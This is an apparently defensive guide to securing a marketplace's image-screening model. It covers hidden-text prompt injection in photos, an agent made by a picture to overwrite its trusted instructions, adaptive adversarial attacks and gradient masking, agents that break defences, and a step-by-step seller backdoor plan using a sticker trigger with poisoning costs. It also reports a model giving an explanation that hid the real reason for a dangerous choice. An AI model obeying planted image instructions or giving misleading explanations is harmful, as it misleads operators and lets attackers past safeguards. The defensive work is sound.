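### Limiting what the model can do

OpenAI has acknowledged that attacks through hidden instructions can probably never be ruled out completely, as The Decoder reports. The marketplace should therefore plan for the model to obey a seller at some point. Privilege separation, an old principle of computer security, gives each part of a system only the permissions that its task requires. For the marketplace, it leads to this procedure:

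1. Fix the answers. The software asks the same question about every photograph and accepts only "prohibited", "permitted" or "unsure". Ordinary code sends "unsure", and any other output, to a reviewer.

2. Keep tools and private data out of reach. The model receives the picture and the question, but no account records, passwords or network access. It starts afresh for each upload, so one seller's picture can't influence the answer for the next.

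3. Check the text separately. A text-recognition program looks for writing in both the full-size picture and the model input, because shrinking can reveal hidden instructions. If it finds any, the software covers the writing and runs the model again. The listing goes to a reviewer unless both runs return "permitted".

4. Require a person's confirmation before any consequential action, such as closing an account or reporting a seller to the police. The reviewer should look at the photograph itself, because the model's summary may repeat what the attacker wrote.

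The third step lets text count against a listing but never in its favour. The word "prescription" on a box can still trigger a flag, but "plastic toy" on a card can't get a knife approved. Covering all writing also avoids having to decide which words are dangerous. That would be difficult, because the signs that Burbano and colleagues tested also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. The step fails if the text-recognition program misses writing that the model can read. Some honest sellers of toy knives in labelled boxes will also have to wait for a reviewer.

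Burbano and colleagues object that filtering out text works only in very restricted settings. A self-driving car, for example, may have to follow a road worker's handwritten sign. They argue that such a system must check whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation. The objection is convincing for cars, but the marketplace is one of the restricted settings, since sellers have no legitimate reason to give the marketplace's model instructions.

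The first two steps still limit the damage when the model is completely wrong. Let $A$ be the set of answers that the software accepts, and $h(y)$ the harm done by the action it takes on answer $y$. For every picture $x$ and every model $f$ whose answer the software accepts,

$$h(f(x)) \le \max_{y \in A} h(y)$$

If the model can only return one of the three fixed answers, the worst result of one upload is that one prohibited listing goes live, even if the seller controls the answer entirely. If the model can also approve other listings or look up buyers' addresses, the seller could trigger those actions too.

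The limit has to be in ordinary code outside the model. Forbidding the model to use a tool in the prompt isn't enough, because the model may follow text in the picture instead. For example, Chen and colleagues connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to a public chat channel, where a stranger's picture made it overwrite a file of trusted instructions. The altered file then allowed the stranger to run programs on the owner's server. If the agent had lacked permission to change that file, the stranger could not have gained access this way, even though the model followed the instructions in the picture.

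### Why a forced choice can still be wrong

Limiting a model to a fixed list of answers reduces the harm but doesn't make the chosen answer correct. The drone in the CHAI study could choose only between two roofs, and the signs still sent it to the wrong one most of the time. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a system that accepted only "stop" and "go" would have blocked the answer "eject" but accepted the wrong answer "go" from the other altered picture.

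The marketplace's list of answers has to include "permitted", which is the answer the seller wants. Adding "unsure" helps with strange or blurred photographs that nobody has manipulated. It helps less against an attack, because an attacker who can raise the score for "permitted" above "prohibited" can usually raise it above "unsure" too.

### Whether the marketplace should use such a model

The main advantage of a vision-language model is its broader knowledge. If the marketplace bans a new kind of weapon, it has to collect and label photographs before a classifier can recognise the weapon. With a vision-language model, it can describe the weapon in a sentence and start screening the same day. The model may also recognise a knife disguised as a pen, even if that kind of knife never appeared in the classifier's training data.

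The model can also explain its answers, which may help a reviewer find mistakes. In the robot-car test, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as the reason to go, so a reviewer would have seen the problem. But in a DriveLM example, a sign made the model choose to turn left towards people crossing the road, and its explanation cited the traffic signal and road markings instead. A suspicious explanation is therefore a good reason to look closer, but reviewers should treat a plausible one as weak evidence that the answer is right. If the marketplace asks for explanations, it should request them in a separate run after the decision and show them only to reviewers, as plain text that no program acts on.

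The marketplace can get these benefits while keeping its classifier. It can run both models and send a listing to a reviewer if either one flags it. Then even a seller who completely controls the vision-language model's answer is no better off than if the marketplace used only the classifier. Letting the vision-language model clear listings that the classifier has flagged would save reviewers' time, but it would also give every seller with a flagged knife a reason to add text to the image to influence the model.

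The marketplace should start by using the second model to screen only uploads from new accounts. With a false alarm rate of 1%, screening every upload would add about 10,000 reviews a day, as with the detectors of manipulated pictures. Screening only the 20,000 uploads from new accounts would add 200, or less than two hours of work. Examining each of these photographs with and without its text would take under six hours of processor time, assuming half a second per run.

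## Testing the whole pipeline against an attacker who knows the defences

Suppose the marketplace now has area scaling, recompression after the resize, a robust model for new accounts and a second model that reads text. To find out how often a seller who knows about all four defences gets a knife listed, the marketplace has to attack its own system, because a vendor's figure for any one defence doesn't show this.

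### The order of the tests

1. Fix the threat model and the rule for success before anyone sees a result. For the marketplace, an attack succeeds if a listing goes live without review and buyers would still recognise the prohibited item in the photograph.
2. Measure clean accuracy and false alarms with every defence switched on. A system that sends every upload to a reviewer would pass all the later steps.
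3. Run a standard set of attacks on the model.
4. Design adaptive attacks for the defences that are actually in place.
5. Repeat the attacks through the deployed pipeline, from the uploaded file to the published listing.
6. Report the worst result, counting a photograph as lost if any of the attacks succeeded on it.

A model that fails the third step can go back to its developers before anyone starts the fourth and fifth, which take much more work. The sixth step matters because a model can do well on average and still fail in some cases. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading models across several kinds of change.

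### What AutoAttack's four parts catch

The usual choice for the third step is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It has no settings to adjust, so the developers of a defence can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones.

Two of the four parts are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, they continue from the best picture so far. This catches defences that looked strong only because the tester chose a poor step size.

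The first version raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and can fail when a model is extremely confident. Suppose a vendor multiplies all of the marketplace model's logits by 100. Every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but a knife photograph with logits of 2 and 0 now has logits of 200 and 0. The score for "permitted" is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so PGD has no direction to move in, even though the model is as easy to mislead as before.

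The second version avoids this by using a ratio of logit differences as its loss:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

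The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer instead of the most harmful change within the budget. It also uses gradients, but it works on some models where PGD fails. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that only makes gradients useless. It changes square regions at random, keeps the changes that help the attack, and stops after 5,000 queries.

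Three CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's tests, at a budget of about 8/255, show why one attack isn't enough. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | Worst of the four per picture | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| B | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
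| C | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Cross-entropy PGD barely affected the first two defences, and FAB had no effect on the third. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

The marketplace can't run the standard version unchanged, because that version needs a third-largest logit and nine wrong classes to target, and the marketplace's model has only two classes. The tester can replace the ratio with the difference between the two logits, as NVIDIA's engineers did for "stop" and "go".

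Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the ultimate attack. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves a model easy to mislead but prevents an attacker from using the model's gradients to work out how. *REGroup* (2020) lists three forms, in which gradients shrink almost to zero, disappear altogether, or become too noisy to follow. The rounding in the marketplace's recompression would make them disappear altogether.

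A defence can hide gradients without anyone intending it to. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) mentions a comparison with reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. According to research that Talluri cites, even TRADES, a standard loss for adversarial training, can hide gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

Several results should make a tester suspicious:

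- A black-box attack does better than the white-box attacks. An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can, so the white-box attacks must be failing to use what they know. In the table, Square Attack left defence C with 20.44% accuracy, while the best white-box attack left it with 32.34%.
- A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget and normally falls.
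- An almost unlimited budget still fails. If an attacker can change each value by half of the brightness range, every photograph can become the same grey rectangle. The model then has to give knives and umbrellas the same answer. On a test with equal numbers of both, a measured accuracy of 70% would prove that the attack wasn't working.

These signs can show that a test is unreliable, but their absence doesn't show that it is reliable.

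### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

The 2024 defence "ensemble everything everywhere" seemed to pass the third check. When an attack with no limit on its changes started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", it produced an image with the features of a cat, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

The defence makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and feeds them together into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every class. A rule called CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then uses the third-highest score for each class. The best version without adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10.

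Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and attacked it at 8/255. They added one technique at a time:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Pictures computed on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
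| Gradients averaged over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack used only existing techniques. The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with an average while computing the attack. With CrossMax, a tiny change to the picture can change which layer supplies the third-highest score, which probably makes the gradient a poor guide. An average changes smoothly, and pictures that fool the averaged copy often fool the original.

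The results come from only 100 test pictures, so the 11.3% figure could easily be off by several points, but an error of that size can't explain a 50-point fall. A vendor who tested only with AutoAttack would have overstated the defence's robust accuracy more than fivefold.

A quick check would have shown that the test was weak. The tester retrains the model's last layer so that every picture has a misclassified version within the allowed amount of change, then runs the original attack. A sound attack should find such a version every time, but the original attack found one in only 60% of cases. The marketplace could ask a vendor for the result of this check.

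Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured the change each attack made to the previous attack's output, so the total change could be ten times the budget. One of the defence's developers found the error. For the corrected PGD attack, one script saved the altered pictures and a separate script tested them against the original defence. Separating these two steps is a sensible rule for any team.

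### Adapting the attack to the marketplace

To design an adaptive attack, the tester works out how each step of the pipeline affects the gradient. Area scaling is a weighted sum, so the tester can compute its gradient exactly. For JPEG compression and random filters, the tester can use the standard methods, BPDA and EOT. If a second model screens the picture, the attack has to lower both models' scores at once, because a listing goes to a reviewer if either model flags it.

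The tester should have the weights, the code and the thresholds, even if sellers don't. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, recommends assuming an attacker who knows the defence and also reporting how much that attacker has to spend. Spending matters because two systems can have the same robust accuracy even if hiding a knife from one takes $5 of computing and hiding it from the other takes $5,000.

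### Why the deployed pipeline has to be the target

Attack tools usually work on the model input, and a mistake in the units there can make the model seem far more robust than it is. The *resnet50* recipe scales red values to the range from 0 to 1, then divides them by 0.229. If an engineer gives the tool a budget of 4/255 but lets it attack the values after this division, the original red values can change by only 4 × 0.229, or about 0.9 brightness levels.

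Errors can also make a system look worse than it is. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, tested a network at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The network helps operators align crystals that deflect stray particles from a beam, and it classifies readings from two radiation monitors rather than pictures. Before the readings reach the network, software scales each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and pads short series with zeros.

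An attack tool that worked directly on the prepared readings reported 9.5% robust accuracy. Many of its apparent successes were impossible because it had changed the padding or produced readings with the wrong mean, which the software would never pass to the network. When Fink and colleagues checked each one against the real pipeline and the permitted noise, robust accuracy was 76.7%. An attack computed through the whole pipeline gave 79.4% both before and after this check.

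Filtering out impossible results after an attack can still leave accuracy overstated. In one test, an attack that was free to change the padding gave a measured accuracy of 71.6%, which rose to 91.9% after impossible results were removed. An attack with the same tool that left the padding unchanged reduced accuracy to 83.8%. The first attack had missed real failures because it relied on changes that could never reach the network. The test set had only 296 series, so differences of a few points mean little, but the same two errors, counting impossible attacks and missing possible ones, can occur with pictures.

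In face recognition, researchers made a similar mistake for years. Some people add faint changes to their own photographs so that recognition systems won't match them, which is an evasion attack from the operator's point of view. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how researchers had tested 13 published methods for making such changes. For most of the methods published since 2022, the researchers had shrunk the whole photograph or a box around the face to the size the network needed. Deployed systems instead find the eyes, nose and mouth, rotate and scale the face to a standard position, and crop it.

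Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same altered photographs through both procedures. One standard attack prevented a match in 54.8% of cases with the whole photograph but in only 24.4% with a realistic crop. When the researchers recomputed the attack to work through the alignment step, however, it succeeded in 74.6% of cases with the realistic crop. Running old attack pictures through the right pipeline is therefore not a sufficient test, because a real attacker will design new ones for it.

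The old changes failed mainly because they depended on the exact positions where the software sampled the photograph. Moving those positions by half an output pixel lowered the attack's success by up to 55.5 points. A marketplace that switches its resizing library could see the same drop and wrongly conclude that the new library had made its model robust.

The similarity thresholds were wrong too. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four, one for each recognition network, which were supposed to let 1% of pairs of different people pass as the same person. With whole photographs, they let through 2.3% to 5.4%, which made impersonation look easier. When the researchers reran two published impersonation methods with thresholds that suited the procedure, the success rates fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. The marketplace should likewise reset its threshold whenever it changes the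 decoder, crop or resize, before running the attacks.

For the final test, the tester saves each manipulated photograph as an ordinary file and uploads it to a copy of the live system. The file passes through the real decoder, the resizing step, all the models and the rules that send listings to reviewers. The tester judges the attack by whether the listing goes live, just as attacks on cars were judged over the whole drive rather than on a single video frame.

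### Agents that break defences

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert, and some defences survived mainly because nobody had spent the time to break them. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents (language models that can write and run code) build these attacks. For the first version, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code, and got the code from 46 papers to run. This gave them 51 real implementations, to which they added 24 tidy ones from a self-study course.

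An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 pictures. It has to run the defence, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step and then extend that step to a full attack. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. This rule is lenient towards defences, since one whose accuracy drops from 90% to 50% counts as unbroken.

In the first version, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences (a figure caption in the same paper gives 17%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. It got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable and broke 11, so most of its failures came before the last step. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow.

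In the version of their paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. An agent's success on exercises is therefore a poor guide to its success on real code.

Nobody seems to have published results with models from 2026. The benchmark's page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of the early failures were ordinary programming problems, so newer models may well do much better, and it would be risky to treat 37% as the current limit.

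Agents can also improve the attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that research agents found new attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones, though against language models rather than image classifiers, and only with access to the weights.

In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. A seller who makes a $40 profit per knife could afford several attempts, so a filter that is merely tedious to break no longer offers much protection. The seller would still need the filter's code or a good copy of it. Open-source code is easy to get, but the marketplace's own rules are harder to obtain, so keeping those rules secret can still delay an attack.

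The marketplace can run the same agents before each release. If an agent's attack succeeds, anyone can rerun it, so it proves the pipeline is vulnerable. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the pipeline is secure, because the agents failed against most of the real defences, including some that people had already broken.

### What the numbers can show

Suppose a tester tries 300 randomly chosen attacks from a fixed collection and none succeeds. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no success in $n$ trials is

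$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 trials, that is about 1%. If each upload had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, a seller with 50 uploads would have a 39% chance of getting at least one knife through. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

The calculation covers only attacks like those in the collection. If all 300 were pixel changes, the result doesn't apply to stickers, however large the sample. It is also valid only if the developers haven't already used the same photographs to improve the system, so the tester needs a new set for each test.

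Small samples leave wide intervals even when some attacks succeed. Lin and colleagues measured 8.3% accuracy with JPEG compression against an informed attacker, but they tested only 60 web pages, so the interval runs from 1.7% to 16.7%. Against an uninformed attacker, accuracy was 40.0%, with an interval from 28.3% to 51.7%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the drop is real, but its size is uncertain.

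The number of attempts matters as much as the sample size. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a prompt injection test in which a single attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%, so neither rate can be calculated from the other. The marketplace should directly measure how often an attacker succeeds within 50 uploads.

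The same test can give two different attack success rates, depending on whether the rate includes photographs the system missed before the attack. If the system flags 950 of 1,000 knife photographs before an attack and 300 after it, robust accuracy is 30%. The attack's success rate is 65% of all the photographs but 68% of those the system flagged at first, so testers have to report which group they used.

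### What a test report must contain

- The dated threat model and the rule for success, with the name of whoever approved them
- The version and settings of every component, including the decoder, the resize, the models and the thresholds
- Clean accuracy and the false alarm rate with all defences switched on
- The number of test photographs, how the tester chose them, and whether the developers had seen them before
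- What the tester knew, and how the adaptive attack dealt with each defence
- Every attack tried, including those that failed, with its settings, the attempts allowed and its cost in money and hours
- Results at several budgets, including an almost unlimited one, and a comparison of black-box with white-box attacks
- Separate results for the model alone and for the deployed pipeline, with the second stated as the share of prohibited listings that went live
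- The worst result per photograph over all attacks, with its range of uncertainty and the group it refers to
- The attacked files and the separate scoring script, so that another team can repeat the measurement
- The attacks in the threat model that nobody tried

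## Running the system: review, retraining, records and legal duties

Even a pipeline that passes every test will let some manipulated images through, and sellers will keep submitting them after testing ends. The marketplace therefore has to limit what a seller gains when one gets through, keep manipulated photographs out of the training data, and keep enough records to find out later what went wrong. There is little public evidence on how well these measures work in practice. Zhang points out that companies have little incentive to publish their defences in detail, so the marketplace's figures can only illustrate the trade-offs.

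### Making a successful attack worth less

The marketplace can hold a new seller's money until a week after delivery. If buyers' reports and later checks expose 60% of the knives by then, the expected gain per knife falls from $40 to $16, which is less than the $20 price of a new account. Honest sellers must also wait for their money, and some will leave. Dishonest sellers can sell several knives at once from one account, so the marketplace should also limit the number of open sales per account. These sellers may also ask buyers to pay outside the platform.

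The marketplace can withhold the buyer's address from the seller for a day after the order and run slower checks before the knife can be sent. Holding the payment wouldn't recover a knife that had already been delivered. Only listings with an order need these checks, so they can be much more thorough than the checks on every upload. The seller must not be able to replace the photographs during that day. Actions against sellers should also be reversible, because most alarms are false and hiding a listing for a day does much less harm than closing an account.

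Limiting uploads per account makes an attack more expensive. Suppose each upload has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. With 50 uploads per account, an attacker needs about 2.5 accounts on average, which cost $51. With ten uploads per account, the attacker needs about 10.5 accounts, which cost $209. The lower limit will annoy honest sellers who have many clothes to list, and attackers will respond by buying old accounts from other people. The marketplace should therefore also count attempts per device and per bank account.

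Returning decisions without scores requires no extra computing, but it leaves an honest seller not knowing why a listing failed. The marketplace can tell the seller which rule the item appears to break, but it should withhold the detail that exposed the item, because a dishonest seller would cover that detail next time.

### Choosing what people review

Reviewers should see photographs with scores near the threshold and items that could do serious harm. They also need a random sample of photographs that the model accepted with high confidence, because a successful attack often produces a wrong answer with a high score.

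The source of this sample affects how many manipulated photographs reviewers see. If they check 1,000 random photographs a day out of a million, they will see one of the 100 manipulated ones about every ten days. If they draw the 1,000 from the 20,000 uploads by new accounts, which include 80 manipulated ones, they will see about four a day. Either sample takes just over eight hours to check at 30 seconds per photograph.

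Sellers can flood the review queue with harmless borderline items, such as toy knives, to make reviewers hurry. A limit on queued listings per account makes this harder. Reviewers may also just agree with the model, so they should decide before they see its score. The marketplace can measure how often reviewers miss a knife by mixing photographs of known knives into the queue.

### Why a second model may add little

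Suppose two models each miss 10% of manipulated photographs, and a listing goes live only if both miss it. If their failures are independent, 1% get through. If both models fail on the same photographs, 10% get through and the second model adds nothing except false alarms. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the failures, the share that gets through is

$$0.1^2 + \rho \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$$

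With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of the photographs fool both models. That share could fall below 1% only if each model did better than usual on the photographs that fool the other. This is unlikely for two models trained alike, since altered photographs that fool one often fool the other.

The marketplace can measure the dependence by collecting photographs that fool the first model and counting how many also fool the second. This count underestimates the risk, because a seller who knows about both models will look for photographs that fool both.

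A signal that doesn't come from the pixels, such as the parcel's weight, the price, complaints from earlier buyers or the account's age, is more likely to be independent of the image analysis. Each has drawbacks. For example, somebody has to weigh the parcels, and using account age favors old accounts over new ones. Sellers can also adapt, for instance by adding weight to a parcel, but they have to get past two unrelated checks at once.

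### How a seller can plant a backdoor

Suppose the marketplace retrains its model every month and labels a photograph "permitted" if the listing stayed online for 30 days without a complaint. Sellers then help to write the training data. They can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger of their choice:

1. The seller picks a trigger, such as a red sticker with a white star.
2. The seller uploads many harmless items with the sticker in the picture. The listings stay online, and the marketplace correctly labels them "permitted".
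3. During retraining, the model finds that the sticker appears only in permitted listings and starts to treat it as evidence for that answer.
4. The model classifies photographs without the sticker as before, so ordinary tests don't reveal the change.
5. The seller photographs a knife beside the sticker.

Unlike an adversarial patch, the sticker needs no calculated pattern, because training creates the weakness. The attack works best if the harmless items are hard to classify, since a model that already recognises an umbrella will learn little from the sticker. Knives with the sticker that were missed and entered the training data as "permitted" would teach the model the trigger more directly.

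*Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) traces this research to 2012, when Biggio and colleagues used poisoned data to make an older type of classifier less accurate. Attacks using visible triggers and wrong labels followed in 2017. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues introduced correctly labeled pictures whose internal features resemble those of a different picture, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

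### How few planted pictures are enough

A backdoor can work almost every time while accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changes. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several classifiers on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. On the digits, accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, and the trigger was highly effective against every classifier. On the clothing, accuracy fell most for a simple linear classifier with 20% of its training data poisoned. It lost 3.3 points, and the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

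An attack can succeed when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025), a model learned to control a vehicle from images and an expert's actions. The researchers added a red patch of 3 by 3 pixels to 5% of the pictures in which the expert accelerated, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, and left the labels correct. The patch controlled the model almost every time, but without it the model performed about as well as an unpoisoned one. *CIS-BA* (2025) used an everyday scene as the trigger, a person holding an umbrella overhead. Its attack on an object detector reached its full success rate once about 0.9% of the training pictures were poisoned.

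These results leave open whether the share or the number of poisoned pictures matters. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that it was the number. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives theoretical conditions under which a single poisoned example is enough.

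If the marketplace retrains on 10 million photographs and an attacker needs 0.9% of them, the attack takes 90,000 uploads from 1,800 accounts and costs $36,000. If 250 photographs are enough, it takes five accounts and costs $100. The figure of 250 relies on a result for text and may not hold for photographs, but it is the safer one to plan for.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor for that class. With only two classes, the marketplace has almost nothing to compare. The search can also miss a trigger that isn't a small pattern, such as a person holding an umbrella.

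Fine-Pruning, from 2018, switches off neurons that stay inactive on trusted pictures and then trains the network a little more. Attackers can evade this by making the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary recognition. Other methods look for training pictures whose internal features differ from the rest of their class, and attackers have learned to make poisoned pictures that blend in. These checks are worth running on a downloaded model, but a clean result doesn't show that the model is safe.

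*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that no efficient method can find every backdoor. In one construction, a dishonest company that trains the model adds a hidden check for a digital signature in faint details of the input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else will find a triggering picture by testing. In the other, the company tampers with the random numbers used in training. Even someone with the weights and the training data then can't efficiently tell the network from one trained honestly.

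Both proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, and that the attacker carries out the training. The second proof also covers only certain kinds of network. A seller who only uploads photographs doesn't have that control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that this makes a large difference. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training has then learned the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If $V(x)=1$ means that $x$ contains the trigger and $h$ is the defender's reconstruction, then

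$$\Pr[h(x)\ne V(x)] \le \varepsilon_1 \Pr[V(x)=1] + \varepsilon_0 \Pr[V(x)=0]$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggered pictures on which the backdoor fails and $\varepsilon_0$ the share of other pictures on which it fires by mistake. If these are 5% and 1%, and half the pictures contain the trigger, the reconstruction is wrong at most 3% of the time.

In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the theorem does not cover poisoned inputs optimised for a secret trigger, and reconstructing a backdoor's rule is different from discovering that the backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, which the marketplace might have only after an attack, and only if it kept the files.

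### Retraining on uploads

The marketplace can reduce the risk with the following procedure:

1. **Record the origin.** Store the account, device and upload time with each photograph, and note who or what assigned the label.
2. **Quarantine.** Wait two months before training on an upload, and discard photographs from accounts closed in the meantime. Accept at most five photographs per account, which raises the cost of planting 250 from $100 to $1,000. Knives that a reviewer has confirmed can skip the wait, so the model still learns new disguises quickly.
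3. **Sample.** Have reviewers label a random sample without seeing the existing labels. A sample of 10,000 from 10 million has only a 22% chance of including any of 250 poisoned photographs, so software should also list unusual objects that keep appearing in permitted listings from new accounts.
4. **Compare with a fixed trusted test set.** Staff take these photographs themselves, and none of them ever enter the training data. The set should include knives beside the unusual objects from step 3, because a clean test set alone would miss a backdoor. If the new model misses knives that the old one flagged, the old one stays in service until someone has explained why.

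A patient seller with many old accounts can still get past the procedure. It also doesn't help against a backdoor already present in downloaded weights. Training from scratch would avoid that risk but cost much more.

### What to record

To reconstruct an incident, the marketplace needs for each upload:

- the original file and its hash
- the standard pixel array and the model input
- the versions and settings of the decoder, resizer, filters, models and thresholds
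- every model's score, the final decision, and the reviewer's name if there was one
- the account, the time, the number of earlier attempts and the message the seller received

The pixel arrays take up the most storage. A million arrays a day, at 15 MB each, need 15 terabytes, compared with 0.15 terabytes for the model inputs. The marketplace could keep full arrays only for the 20,000 uploads from new accounts, which would need 0.3 terabytes, and keep hashes for the rest. If it also archives the software, it can recreate the other arrays from the original files and use the hashes to check that they match exactly.

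These records contain hostile files and pictures of people's homes. Only the isolated decoder should open the files, few employees should have access, and each record needs a deletion date.

### Responding to a discovered attack

Suppose a buyer reports a flick knife that the model scored at 0.02. The marketplace hides the listing, holds the payout and saves the records before anyone deletes them. An engineer then runs the original file through the archived software and looks for the step where the knife disappeared. If the standard array shows an umbrella, the decoder is at fault. If the array shows a knife but the model input doesn't, the resizing step is at fault. If the knife is clearly visible in the model input, the model made the mistake, and the engineer looks for stickers, text and calculated pixel changes.

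Next, the marketplace can look for other cases by searching for similar photographs, shared devices and the same sticker, then screening live listings again with a second model. Until it has a permanent fix, it can send every new listing in the affected category to reviewers.

If the training data was poisoned, the marketplace goes back to the last model trained before the poisoned uploads, removes those uploads from the training data and retrains. It should test any fix with new attacks designed to defeat it, since the reported photograph shows only one way to fool the system. It also has to inform affected buyers, its suppliers and any authority specified by law.

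### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the most direct legal duty. High-risk AI systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned data, poisoned components and adversarial examples. Systems that keep learning in use must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

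These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Screening photographs of goods isn't one of them, so Article 15 probably won't apply to the marketplace.

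*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and machine learning research. A European standard is supposed to supply the detail. CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, lists adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and acceptance criteria in its contents. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page that the standard will include objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. The public consultation was due to end on 15 July 2026, and the text may still change.

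CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows such drafts to skip the final vote after a positive consultation. Comments from the consultation can then be addressed only in the next version, so the first version may contain known weaknesses.

### ETSI, ISO/IEC and the rules for medical devices and vehicles

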